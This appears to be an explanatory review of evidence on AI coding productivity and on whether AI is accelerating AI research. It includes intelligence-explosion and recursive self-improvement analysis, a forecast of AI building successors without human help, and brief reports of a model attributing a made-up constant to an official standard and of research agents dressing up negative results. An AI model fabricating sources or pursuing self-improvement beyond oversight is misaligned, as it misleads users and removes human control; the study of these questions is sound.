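Developers often try a new tool at the start of a busy period, so comparing their output before and after would credit the tool with work they would have done anyway. To avoid this, Demirer and colleagues paired each adopter with a developer from one year earlier who had opened a pull request on the same calendar date and had been similarly active over the preceding 12 weeks. They chose developers from a year earlier because many people who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately. They then compared how much each developer's output had changed from their own earlier average.

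The researchers checked their method by applying it to two products without AI. Developers who bought GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, were more active at first, but the increase soon disappeared. Those who began to use Docker, which packages programs so that they run on any machine, still made 23% more commits months later. A busy period around the time developers adopt a tool might therefore explain a good part of the 36% gain from autocomplete, but it can't explain most of the 109% gain from supervised agents. Docker may also have made people more productive, so the 23% may not be due only to a busy period.

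The averages count every developer equally, so a developer who goes from one commit a week to two raises them as much as one who goes from 50 to 100. Supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers but by 62% among the most active quarter, who did most of the work. If we weight each quarter by its commits, the total rises by roughly 70% instead of 109%.

Counting releases has two further problems as a measure of output. The researchers could not calculate a percentage change for anybody who had released nothing in the weeks before adoption, which was most of the sample, so the percentage leaves out people who published their first program because AI made it possible. Releases also vary in how much new work they contain. If a team publishes a new version on the first of every month, its release count stays the same even if AI doubles the number of features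 in each version.

### What an elasticity of 0.25 implies

Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity of substitution from autocomplete alone, because it affects only the writing of code. In their model, every later stage combines what arrives from the stage before with a fixed amount of human effort. If *G* is the factor by which output rose at one stage, the factor at the next is

(0.75*G*^−3 + 0.25)^(−1/3)

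The 0.75 is the elasticity of each stage's output with respect to the output it receives from the previous stage. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, and applying the formula five times gives the predictions below. The last column shows the formula's predictions for an unlimited supply of code.

| | Measured | Predicted | Predicted with unlimited code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files changed | +51% | +54% | +59% |
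| Commits | +36% | +30% | +32% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% | +20% |
| Repositories worked on | +14% | +13% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% | +9% |

In this model, going from about three times as much code to an infinite amount adds less than half a percentage point to releases, so a tool that only writes code can barely increase releases any further.

The researchers call the result suggestive. The fit is less impressive than it looks, because they chose two numbers to match five. They also assumed that both numbers are the same at every stage and that people don't move their effort to the stages that are falling behind.

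Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, about twice the model's limit for what unlimited code alone could achieve, because they also help developers organise changes and prepare pull requests. The limit therefore depends on which stages of development a tool can help with, and newer tools help with more of them.

### More apps, but no more use

A release on GitHub may have no users, so Demirer and colleagues also looked at four places where people get software. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Google's store for Android phones had been shrinking for years, but its new apps recovered from about 42,000 a month to 60,000. New extensions for the Chrome browser more than doubled from their 2023 level. There was little change on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

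The researchers then measured how much people used each month's new apps in their first three months, judging by ratings on iPhones and downloads on Android and Chrome. Total use did not rise on any of the three platforms. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%, and the share of new Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

Their conclusion that the extra apps brought consumers little benefit, even by matching people with apps that suit them better, goes too far. If the number of new iPhone apps doubles while the share with at least ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, a third more apps find a small audience. Those users may be better off even if they spend no more time on their phones. The analysis gives a free app that saves a dentist an hour a week no more weight than a game somebody deletes the next day.

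The study measures quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads, and covers only part of the software industry. It leaves out software that companies sell to other companies or write for themselves, as well as tools aimed at people who can't program, and its GitHub data come from public projects. AI may do the most good in the areas it leaves out, for example by letting an accounts department write a small program that nobody would have paid for before.

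### Did AI save experienced programmers time?

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial for METR to test whether AI shortens individual tasks, which counting output can't show. Sixteen developers listed real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each task. Across the 246 tasks, they took 19% longer when they could use AI.

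The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%. Surveys in which programmers estimate their own gains are therefore weak evidence.

Domenic Denicola, one of the participants, maintains jsdom, a project of over a million lines of code that imitates a web browser. He reported that AI-written code kept breaking the project's conventions, even when the neighbouring files were full of examples, so he had to check everything. When he disputed a constant that one model had made up, its replies still attributed the constant to an official web standard. He nevertheless found working with AI more engaging than typing dozens of similar tests, which may be why it felt faster. He expected better results from running several agents at once, because he could review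 one agent's work while another was stuck.

The tools in that trial are now history. METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025 and reported the results in February 2026.

| | Time per job with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 developers, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| 10 of the same developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
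| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include zero, so these figures alone don't prove that AI saved any time. Some summaries get the change wrong. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, says the original group's result was "essentially unchanged", but it went from a slowdown to an apparent saving.

METR thinks AI probably saves more time than the experiment measured, because AI had become so useful that developers' reluctance to work without it skewed the results. Some refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part withheld some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

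Leaving out the jobs that AI speeds up most can hide almost all of its effect. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour jobs on which AI saves no time, and one 20-hour job that AI cuts to two hours. AI reduces the total from 38 hours to 20. If the developer withholds the long job from the experiment, the measured saving is zero.

METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged busy people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once struggled to estimate how long each task had taken. METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" of the size of the change. But both the direction of the results and the developers' behaviour suggest that AI had become more useful within a year.

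### A company that set out to double its output

Tasks that take an hour or two don't show what happens when a whole company adopts AI. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company gave its engineers a year to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) they merged into the main version of the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

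| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that the company labels as written by AI | Near zero | About 90% |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

Ten months after the announcement, output per developer was 2.09 times its earlier level. But some of the rise came in months when all developers' output was growing, whether or not they had just started using AI. When He and colleagues compared developers within the same month, they estimated that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Using two other methods, the estimated increases from adopting AI were 14% and 18%, though the 18% increase could be due to chance. Those methods may underestimate AI's effect, because they treat any growth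 that all developers share as unrelated to AI.

The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers weren't splitting work into smaller pieces, which would have been the easiest way to cheat on a public target. They also produced about twice as many pull requests for new features. They worked about one extra day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain.

Code quality didn't visibly collapse either. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a fix than with a new feature. These measures could miss security holes or code that will be hard to change in three years.

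The company gave its staff unlimited use of AI and had many new projects, so He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on what a typical firm would see. The gain was 44% in repositories created since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, and the 12% gain could be due to chance. This fits METR's first trial, in which experts worked on large, mature projects. By April 2026 the company was spending $856 a month per developer on Claude Code, or roughly $19 per pull request. That is little compared with an engineer's pay, but it is worth spending only if the extra pull requests are useful.

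The main gap in the study by He and colleagues is that it did not measure what the extra code achieved. A Harvard study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton comes closer. It covers more than 700 companies up to March 2026 and uses their records of bugs, tasks and large new features, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. After companies introduced AI agents, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%. There was no statistically significant change in how fast teams completed tasks and features, or in the size or complexity of those tasks and features.

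This helps address the possibility that each release contains more than before, since teams should then have been finishing more features. But a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't rule out a modest gain, and companies may not record every small improvement that AI makes easy enough to do.

### How much code AI writes

AI companies often cite how much of their own code AI writes. Google's chief executive said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025.

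The figures are much lower elsewhere. Demirer and colleagues found that by early 2026, developers credited Claude Code with just over 5% of all public commits on GitHub, though many people use AI without recording it. In the Harvard study, agents accounted for about 11% of pull requests in March 2026.

These shares show how widely AI is used, but not how much more software people get. If AI writes 80% of a company's code, the company may be producing five times as much code as before, with people writing their usual amount, or the same amount as before, with people writing a fifth of it. Compilers, the programs that turn a programmer's text into instructions for a machine, have written nearly all machine code for decades, and nobody uses that share to measure output. Companies also calculate these shares differently, and those that sell AI benefit from a high number.

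### The Bun rewrite

The rewrite of Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, shows how fast AI can work when people have already decided what a program should do. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, explains how he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to move Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust. Anthropic had bought Bun the previous December, so Sumner works for the company that made the model.

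The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes an 11-day project to rewrite Bun in Rust. Working in parallel, 64 copies of Claude rewrote 535,496 lines in about two days. Each commit had to pass two reviews designed to find faults. At first none of the new code compiled, and Claude spent about 12 more hours fixing some 1,600 errors.

A person reading 400 lines an hour, eight hours a day, would need more than 300 working days to review the million lines this added, and Sumner didn't try. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Sumner's explanation that Bun already had a test suite with a million checks, which worked whatever language Bun was written in. Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the output for problems and changing the instructions when he found one.

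In Brooks's terms, nearly all the essential difficulty had been resolved before the work began. The old program defined exactly what the new one had to do, and the tests checked whether it did. Bun resembles the mathematical problems that AI solved in 2026, for which a computer could check every answer. Few projects start with a complete working example of what they are supposed to build.

The result also shows that a very large amount of coding can have a small effect. Claude Code has run on the new version of Bun since June 2026. Willison confirmed this on his own computer and quotes Sumner's report that Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux but "barely anyone noticed". That counts as a success, because the rewrite was meant to change Bun's programming language without disrupting users. It may also make Bun easier to improve later. But counting the lines written would greatly overstate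 how much users gained.

### Review, demand or delay?

Slow human review is the most popular explanation for why so little of the extra code becomes useful software. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as much to read. In the Harvard study, the time between submitting a pull request and merging it rose by 49%, and reviewers asked for changes nearly twice as often. *Augmentation with Dilution* (Zhang, Jiang and Koziolek, 2026) found a smaller shift of the same kind in 11,097 open-source repositories, where reviews became about 5% deeper after agents arrived.

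But companies can hand much of their code review to AI, as the company in He and colleagues' study did, and many open-source projects skip review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects merge pull requests from agents slightly faster than those from people, perhaps because agents get simpler jobs. If reading code were the only obstacle, projects that stopped reading it should be producing far more finished software, but nobody has shown that they are.

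Skipping review may also cause problems that take time to appear. *Vibe Coding* cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells tools for monitoring engineering teams. Bugs per developer and failures per pull request grew several times faster than output. *Vibe Coding* also gives a first-hand account of one company, where staff saw nothing comparable but didn't count failures directly. Faros has a commercial reason to find problems, but its data cover many more companies.

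Weak demand explains the app stores better than slow review does. People have limited time for apps, and they find new ones through search rankings and recommendations that can feature only some of them. Twice as many apps would therefore share the same audience, however well tested they were. But weak demand can't explain everything either, because Denicola's project had a backlog of bug reports and feature requests from existing users, as most large programs do. Demand for better versions of existing software looks much stronger than demand for another new app.

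Brooks's distinction suggests why review and demand are hard to separate. A reviewer checks both whether a change works and whether the program should include it. An app that nobody downloads may be perfectly written but the wrong thing to build. Both problems come from decisions about what people need, and if AI only writes code faster, the same number of people have to make more of those decisions.

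The remaining explanation is that the benefits will come later. Developers at He and colleagues' company doubled their output only after about nine months of using AI. The study compares this with firms' computer purchases from the 1970s to the 1990s, which brought benefits only after the firms reorganised. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer says today's ways of working date from before AI, and recommends smaller teams and more people on the later stages. Most of the companies in the Harvard study had barely begun such changes, since agents made only about a tenth of their pull requests.

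Better models may matter more than practice. Demirer and colleagues found that, among people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the effect on commits fell, levelled off, and then rose sharply when a stronger model came out in November 2025. A study by He and colleagues found that gains grew with use, but they couldn't separate the effect of practice from that of better models because both increased over the same months. If better models caused the gains, the next ones could help with later stages without firms having to reorganise first.

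So far, newer tools have not turned a larger share of the extra code into releases. For every 1% rise in commits, releases rose by 0.28% with autocomplete and 0.19% with supervised agents. Agents increased releases more than autocomplete did, but the increase in commits grew even more. Of the three supervised agents, only Claude Code had a clear effect on releases, raising them by 29%, while the other two had almost none.

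Developers' own reports don't suggest that the gap is closing quickly either. *AI Coding Tools Speed Up Work But Fuel 'Performative Productivity' Crisis* (Gupta, 2026) describes a survey of more than 1,500 software workers by Atlassian, which sells tools for managing their work. 87% said AI helped them deliver faster, but the share who reported saving at least ten hours a week fell from 68% in 2025 to 25% in 2026. Nearly half spent four or more hours a week on tasks such as checking AI's output and correcting prompts. METR's first trial is a reason to distrust all such estimates, but the fall in reported savings runs against the usual tendency to exaggerate.

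Review seems to be a real limit mostly inside companies, while demand seems to be one mostly for new consumer apps. The case for delay rests on tools that the large studies have not yet covered, because their data end between March and May 2026, before Anthropic released the model that rewrote Bun.

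## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

AI research is largely software development, and the companies that do it can use the most capable AI systems months before their customers can. The core feedback loop of an intelligence explosion can't start unless AI speeds up this research. If AI can do that, the small gains so far in apps and releases may be a poor guide to what comes next.

### What the capability trends show

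Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into a single score. The highest score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI found that the top score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, and puts the recent pace at 14 or 15 points a year. The pace between GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Astra was about 16 points a year. On this scale, progress sped up once, in 2024, and has been nearly steady since.

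METR's time horizons have followed a similar path. Jack Clark's *Automating AI Research* (2026) shows the horizon at a 50% success rate rising from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours in early 2026. In January 2026 METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. Later estimates of the doubling time by Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute are about four months.

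The two records can be compared using Epoch AI's rule of thumb that five more points on the index correspond to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. The futurist Ramez Naam quotes this rule in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026).

| | Index points a year | Doubling time this implies | Doubling time on METR's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier years | about 8 | about 7.5 months | about 7 months (2019 to 2025) |
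| Since 2024 | 14 to 16 | 3.8 to 4.3 months | 3 to 4 months |

The columns agree well, though a rule like this has to come from models that appear on both scales, so they are not independent.

METR's record stops being useful at the level the most capable models have reached. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview had already reached "at least 16 hours" in the spring. The test has too few longer tasks to distinguish a model that manages 20 hours from one that manages 100. The index can still rank newer models, but whether a steady 15 points a year counts as steady progress depends on what a point represents.

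Neither record shows why capability rose. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power used in training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that staff at the leading companies has doubled or tripled each year. Inputs that grow exponentially could produce steady exponential progress without any help from AI. The 2024 speed-up also came too early for AI coding agents to explain it, since Claude Code came out in February 2025. A likelier cause is the arrival of models that reason at length before they answer.

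### What the companies report

In 2026, AI companies began to publish measures of how much of their research AI does. Anthropic rates how large a part Claude plays in its AI research and development. By August, Claude "led" 26% of the work, up from 1% or less early in the year. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) explains that the AI completed this work while people supervised only its general direction. Naam points out that, on Anthropic's chart, AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of tasks but completed none entirely by itself.

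Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. Even an accurate estimate of Claude's share of the work would not measure how much faster research is going. If Claude did 26% of the old workload instantly and everything else stayed the same, Amdahl's law implies that research would run 1.35 times as fast. The gain is smaller if part of that 26% is work nobody would have bothered to do before.

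Other Anthropic measures track Claude's skill rather than its share of the work. In one test, Claude has to speed up the code that trains a language model, and successive models have raised the speed-up from about 3-fold to 52-fold. Anthropic's own training code is unlikely to gain as much, because skilled engineers have already tuned it. Cunningham and colleagues describe a comparison of decisions about AI research made by Claude and by human researchers, which comes closer to measuring research judgement. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the humans half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

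Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) also reports that the number of lines of code each engineer merged per day stayed constant from 2021 to 2024, then rose about eightfold by the second quarter of 2026. Counting lines of code generally exaggerates gains in software, and there is no reason to trust the measure more here.

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It had reported in July that the share of its research computing power devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. This increase shows how much OpenAI's researchers value the help, but it doesn't measure how much faster they get results.

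### Fifteen minutes or several days?

OpenAI's announcement included a chart of how often its models completed research tasks with and without human help, grouped by how long the tasks would take a person. Naam draws a much less impressive conclusion from it. On tasks that would take a person under 15 minutes, the models succeeded without help only 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and July's result was no better than the average.

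METR's tests give much longer times at the same success rate. Mythos Preview could do tasks of about three hours, and the index implies about four hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Naam concludes that real AI research is at least ten times harder for AI than benchmarks suggest, though he admits that the comparison is loose because the tasks differ.

OpenAI's claim and Naam's reading can both be right, because an AI "intern" that needs a supervisor to correct it every hour can still complete a job of several days. OpenAI reports that people intervened in over half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

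The flat line from January to July is harder to interpret. As models improve, researchers probably delegate harder tasks of the same length, so success rates could stay level while ability rises. People may also correct a mistake the model would eventually have found itself, because doing so takes them ten seconds. Still, if AI were close to running research alone, we would expect it to finish nearly all the 15-minute jobs. If a day's project consisted of 32 such jobs, each with an 86% chance of success, and any failure ruined the project, it would succeed less than 1% of the time. Agents that notice and repair their errors do much better than that, so reliable self-correction matters more than the success rate on any single step.

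### METR's investigation of Anthropic

As of September 2026, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. Two months later, METR published the most detailed outside evidence so far. Its researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed staff.

METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025 on the company's own version of the Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that scores grew at 1.9 times the earlier rate after that date (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After allowing for other sources of error, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, and possibly anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

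METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. On the central figures, AI would have made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), still short of a doubling. So Anthropic's September finding and METR's estimate are closer than they look. But METR also saw a private version of the risk report Anthropic published in August, and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* (2026).

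Most of the gain came from AI that assisted researchers rather than replacing them. In informal polls in October, staff who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, a 12-fold gain for individuals amounted to roughly a 1.7-fold gain for the company. Gains in software development shrink in the same way between lines of code and releases.

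The estimate relies heavily on unreleased models. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the speed-up was at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document released with the model in September, and about 1.7 in the card for Haiku 5.5. METR reached 1.9 by adding newer internal models. thezvi concedes that, using only the public models, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying pace had not changed. That would also fit Epoch AI's index, which shows no comparable acceleration over the past year. Anthropic may also have been partly catching up with competitors, which would not raise Epoch AI's index because it tracks the best model from any company.

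Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's own caveats. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. The figure could also underestimate progress in the coming year if AI takes over more research tasks. METR saw no sign that limits in algorithms, computing power or data would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about such limits several times during the investigation and has little confidence in this conclusion.

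Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, argues that the details are commercially sensitive and might show competitors how to speed up too. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the work. Anthropic was about to go public, which gave it an interest in appearing to move fast. METR takes no payment for evaluations, but it depends on companies for access and free use of their models.

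Even with these reservations, METR's report is better evidence of acceleration than anything published before it. METR's staff had not expected to find so much acceleration. But the report does not show that the acceleration sustains itself, because Anthropic kept adding chips throughout. Self-sustaining acceleration would continue even if Anthropic stopped adding them.

### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues have tried to calculate whether the loop could keep accelerating on its own. They rearrange the condition for self-sustaining acceleration so that it becomes a product of three quantities:

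(return to research) × (gain in research effort per index point) × (index points per unit of efficiency) > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. According to a 2024 estimate, algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, and the number of researchers and the supply of chips also grew about threefold a year. The return is therefore about 1, meaning that each doubling of research effort doubles efficiency.

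The paper estimates the last quantity from the relation between computing power and scores on Epoch AI's index, assuming that better algorithms help as much as more chips. Each doubling of computing power goes with about 4.5 more points, or 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm, which the formula uses. The gain in research effort per index point must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% (continuously compounded, equal to an ordinary increase of about 17%). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so on this calculation the switch would have had to raise Anthropic's research productivity by at least 15%.

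The estimate of the actual gain uses just three numbers:

1. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared in February 2025, AI gave engineers no proven advantage, so productivity starts at 1.
2. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold gain in a survey for the Mythos Preview system card.
3. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded (4^(1/16) = 1.09). To meet the threshold, research effort would have had to grow nearly twelvefold over the same 16 points.

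Almost every number here could be wrong by enough to matter. The fourfold gain is engineers' own estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. It also comes from users of Mythos Preview, while the 16-point gap is between two other models. The gain describes human work, which is only part of research effort. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Gain per point | Threshold |
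|---|---|---|
| As published | 9% | 15% |
| The real gain was twofold, not fourfold | 4% | 15% |
| Human work is a third of research effort, the rest mostly chips | 3% | 15% |
| Algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year, not threefold | 9% | 18% |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year | 9% | 7% |

The alternative growth rates and the one-third share come from estimates that the paper cites. With the highest of those growth rates, the loop is already strong enough. With a smaller role for human work, it would have to be about 5 times stronger, which is close to the optimistic end of Naam's estimate of 5 to 10 times.

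The 9% is also an average over more than a year, whereas whether progress is accelerating now depends on the present value. A doubling of research productivity within about 4.5 index points would meet the threshold. Anthropic's staff reported a doubling between Mythos 5 and the company's latest internal model, but they did so in the polls that METR distrusts. Growth in OpenAI's spending on coding models counts against acceleration. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, the same progress implies a lower return, which raises the threshold.

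Two of the paper's economists, in their note for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They do not think the evidence for any particular bottleneck is overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more doubtful. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026) summarises their finding that each unit of AI progress has required more research spending than the last, and that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find. The calibration already allows for ideas getting harder to find, through the return to research, but it lacks a good measurement of how much each better model adds.

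### Two research projects, two rejections

All these figures treat research as a quantity that AI increases. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead gave AI complete projects and asked experts to judge the results. In their method, which they call a shadow evaluation, an agent writes its own paper on the central question of a good research paper that is not yet public, without seeing that paper. The original authors then review the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

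The two questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that works with tables no longer resembles the data it was designed for. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to cover the cost of running itself, credits for graphics chips, and full internet access.

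The agent did all the engineering without human help. It reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected it to get stuck in errors it couldn't fix. But the reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, a "reject" and a "strong reject". They found the experiments poorly chosen and the writing hard to follow, and one said that the agent had concluded from a few failed attempts that no method could work.

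The agents' opening ideas were good and resembled the original authors' early approaches. But the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up too soon. In the persona project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. AI reviewers repeatedly told the agents that their drafts were not good enough, for many of the same reasons that the human experts gave later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They never started again, though one had used just over a third of its model budget when it finished and the other about 40%.

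Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software to check whether their setup had caused the earlier failure. This agent improved on the earlier attempt by finding a real set of shifted data, but it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days and again produced no new contribution.

Two papers are a very small sample. If agents could write an acceptable paper 30% of the time, which was the collaborators' median forecast, they would fail twice in a row about half the time. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Nobody gave a human researcher the same six days, and the original authors had worked for months. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had found nothing, which may have encouraged them to make a negative result look better than it was. The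 researchers could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company limits that model's abilities in advanced AI research.

The researchers also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that recursive self-improvement will soon lead to runaway superintelligence. They published the reviews and the logs they could release so that others can check their interpretation. The reasons for the rejections are more informative than the number of rejections, since the same failings appeared with two different models and agent systems.

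The result also casts doubt on one of Anthropic's measures. According to *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026), the share of open-ended problems that Claude Code solved rose from under 20% in September 2025 to 76% in May 2026. But Kirgis and colleagues note that an AI judged whether those sessions had succeeded. In their experiment, the agents' built-in AI reviewer never accepted a draft, but it mostly returned a "weak reject" where the experts saw no case for acceptance. One outside AI reviewing tool even recommended accepting early drafts.

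Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much the development of the best AI systems depends on open-ended research. If companies can make most of their progress by improving scores that a computer can check, agents that write bad papers could still greatly speed up development.

### Getting better at what can be scored

The feedback loop needs only the narrow skills that improve algorithms. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic progress can accelerate while broad capabilities do not, if successive gains in efficiency improve broad capabilities less and less. Suppose the narrow loop has a total elasticity of 1.2, which is enough to accelerate, and the response of broad capabilities to efficiency weakens by 0.3% for each 1% rise in efficiency. The total for broad capabilities is then 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, so their growth slows while algorithmic progress accelerates.

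The evidence Cunningham and colleagues cite already shows this pattern. Recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on a well-defined optimisation problem, yet the models often fail at complex debugging. Cunningham and colleagues also report a widespread impression that AI left to improve an algorithm by itself finds the easy gains and then stalls. This split may not last, because a system optimising only its test scores might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

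Tom Reed's essay *The Goodhart Singularity* (May 2026) argues that AI needs real problems to learn from. The title alludes to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it. An AI that improves its successors against a fixed set of tests will make them better at those tests, but better at other work only to the extent that the tests resemble it. To find out what the tests miss, developers have to see the system fail at something people want done. This is Kevin Kelly's argument about missing facts, applied to AI development. It is weaker here than in medicine, because people use a popular AI product on millions of real problems a day and many of its failures show up immediately. But it takes much longer to learn whether AI gave good advice about a business strategy or a research programme.

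The researcher Nathan Lambert made a related argument in March 2026 in *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in his newsletter, Interconnects. He accepts that models are becoming central to their own development but expects friction to cancel much of the gain. He argues that an explosion requires a closed loop in which models build models, gains that grow with each round, and no loss of efficiency as the loop runs. He expects these conditions to fail.

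Research that AI can automate tends to be measured by a single score. A developer can have agents reduce a model's error on a test, but a model with lower error is not always more useful. The best researchers make many improvements work together, and Lambert thinks over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1 to 3% of performance. He remembers similar excitement during his doctorate about software that would design AI models automatically, but the software never changed his job.

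Each extra agent also helps less than the one before. A researcher can gain a lot from three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks to give agents every day. Copies of one model also tend to propose similar solutions. Managers still have to decide which projects get scarce chips, and Lambert doubts they will leave billions of dollars of computing power entirely to AI.

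Lambert's objection about supervision is the easiest to challenge, because it assumes that people will keep setting the tasks. An AI that chose good tasks would remove the limit, although the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues suggests that agents are worst at choosing tasks well. Lambert expected progress to look "more linear than exponential" in retrospect, but didn't say in what unit. A straight line on Epoch AI's index is exponential growth in time horizons. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has doubled counts against him only if the pace keeps rising. He predicted that 2026 would feel like a huge step, as companies used AI to refine their whole way of working, and that the gains would then level off.

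### The case for full automation

Clark argued in May 2026 that AI will soon do the remaining human work too. He points to growing time horizons and to systems that now write tests and check code, as well as writing the code itself. Cunningham and colleagues quote his forecast of a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without human help will exist by the end of 2028.

Dwarkesh Patel gives a reason to expect the change to be sudden. According to Noahpinion, he thinks AI research resembles the mathematics that AI does well, because both reward great persistence in collecting easy gains that people have missed. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later one solved a famous problem in 88 hours. The comparison works well for the parts of AI research that a quick experiment can check, but less well for decisions whose value becomes clear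 only after a months-long training run, because no program can confirm them the way Lean confirms a proof.

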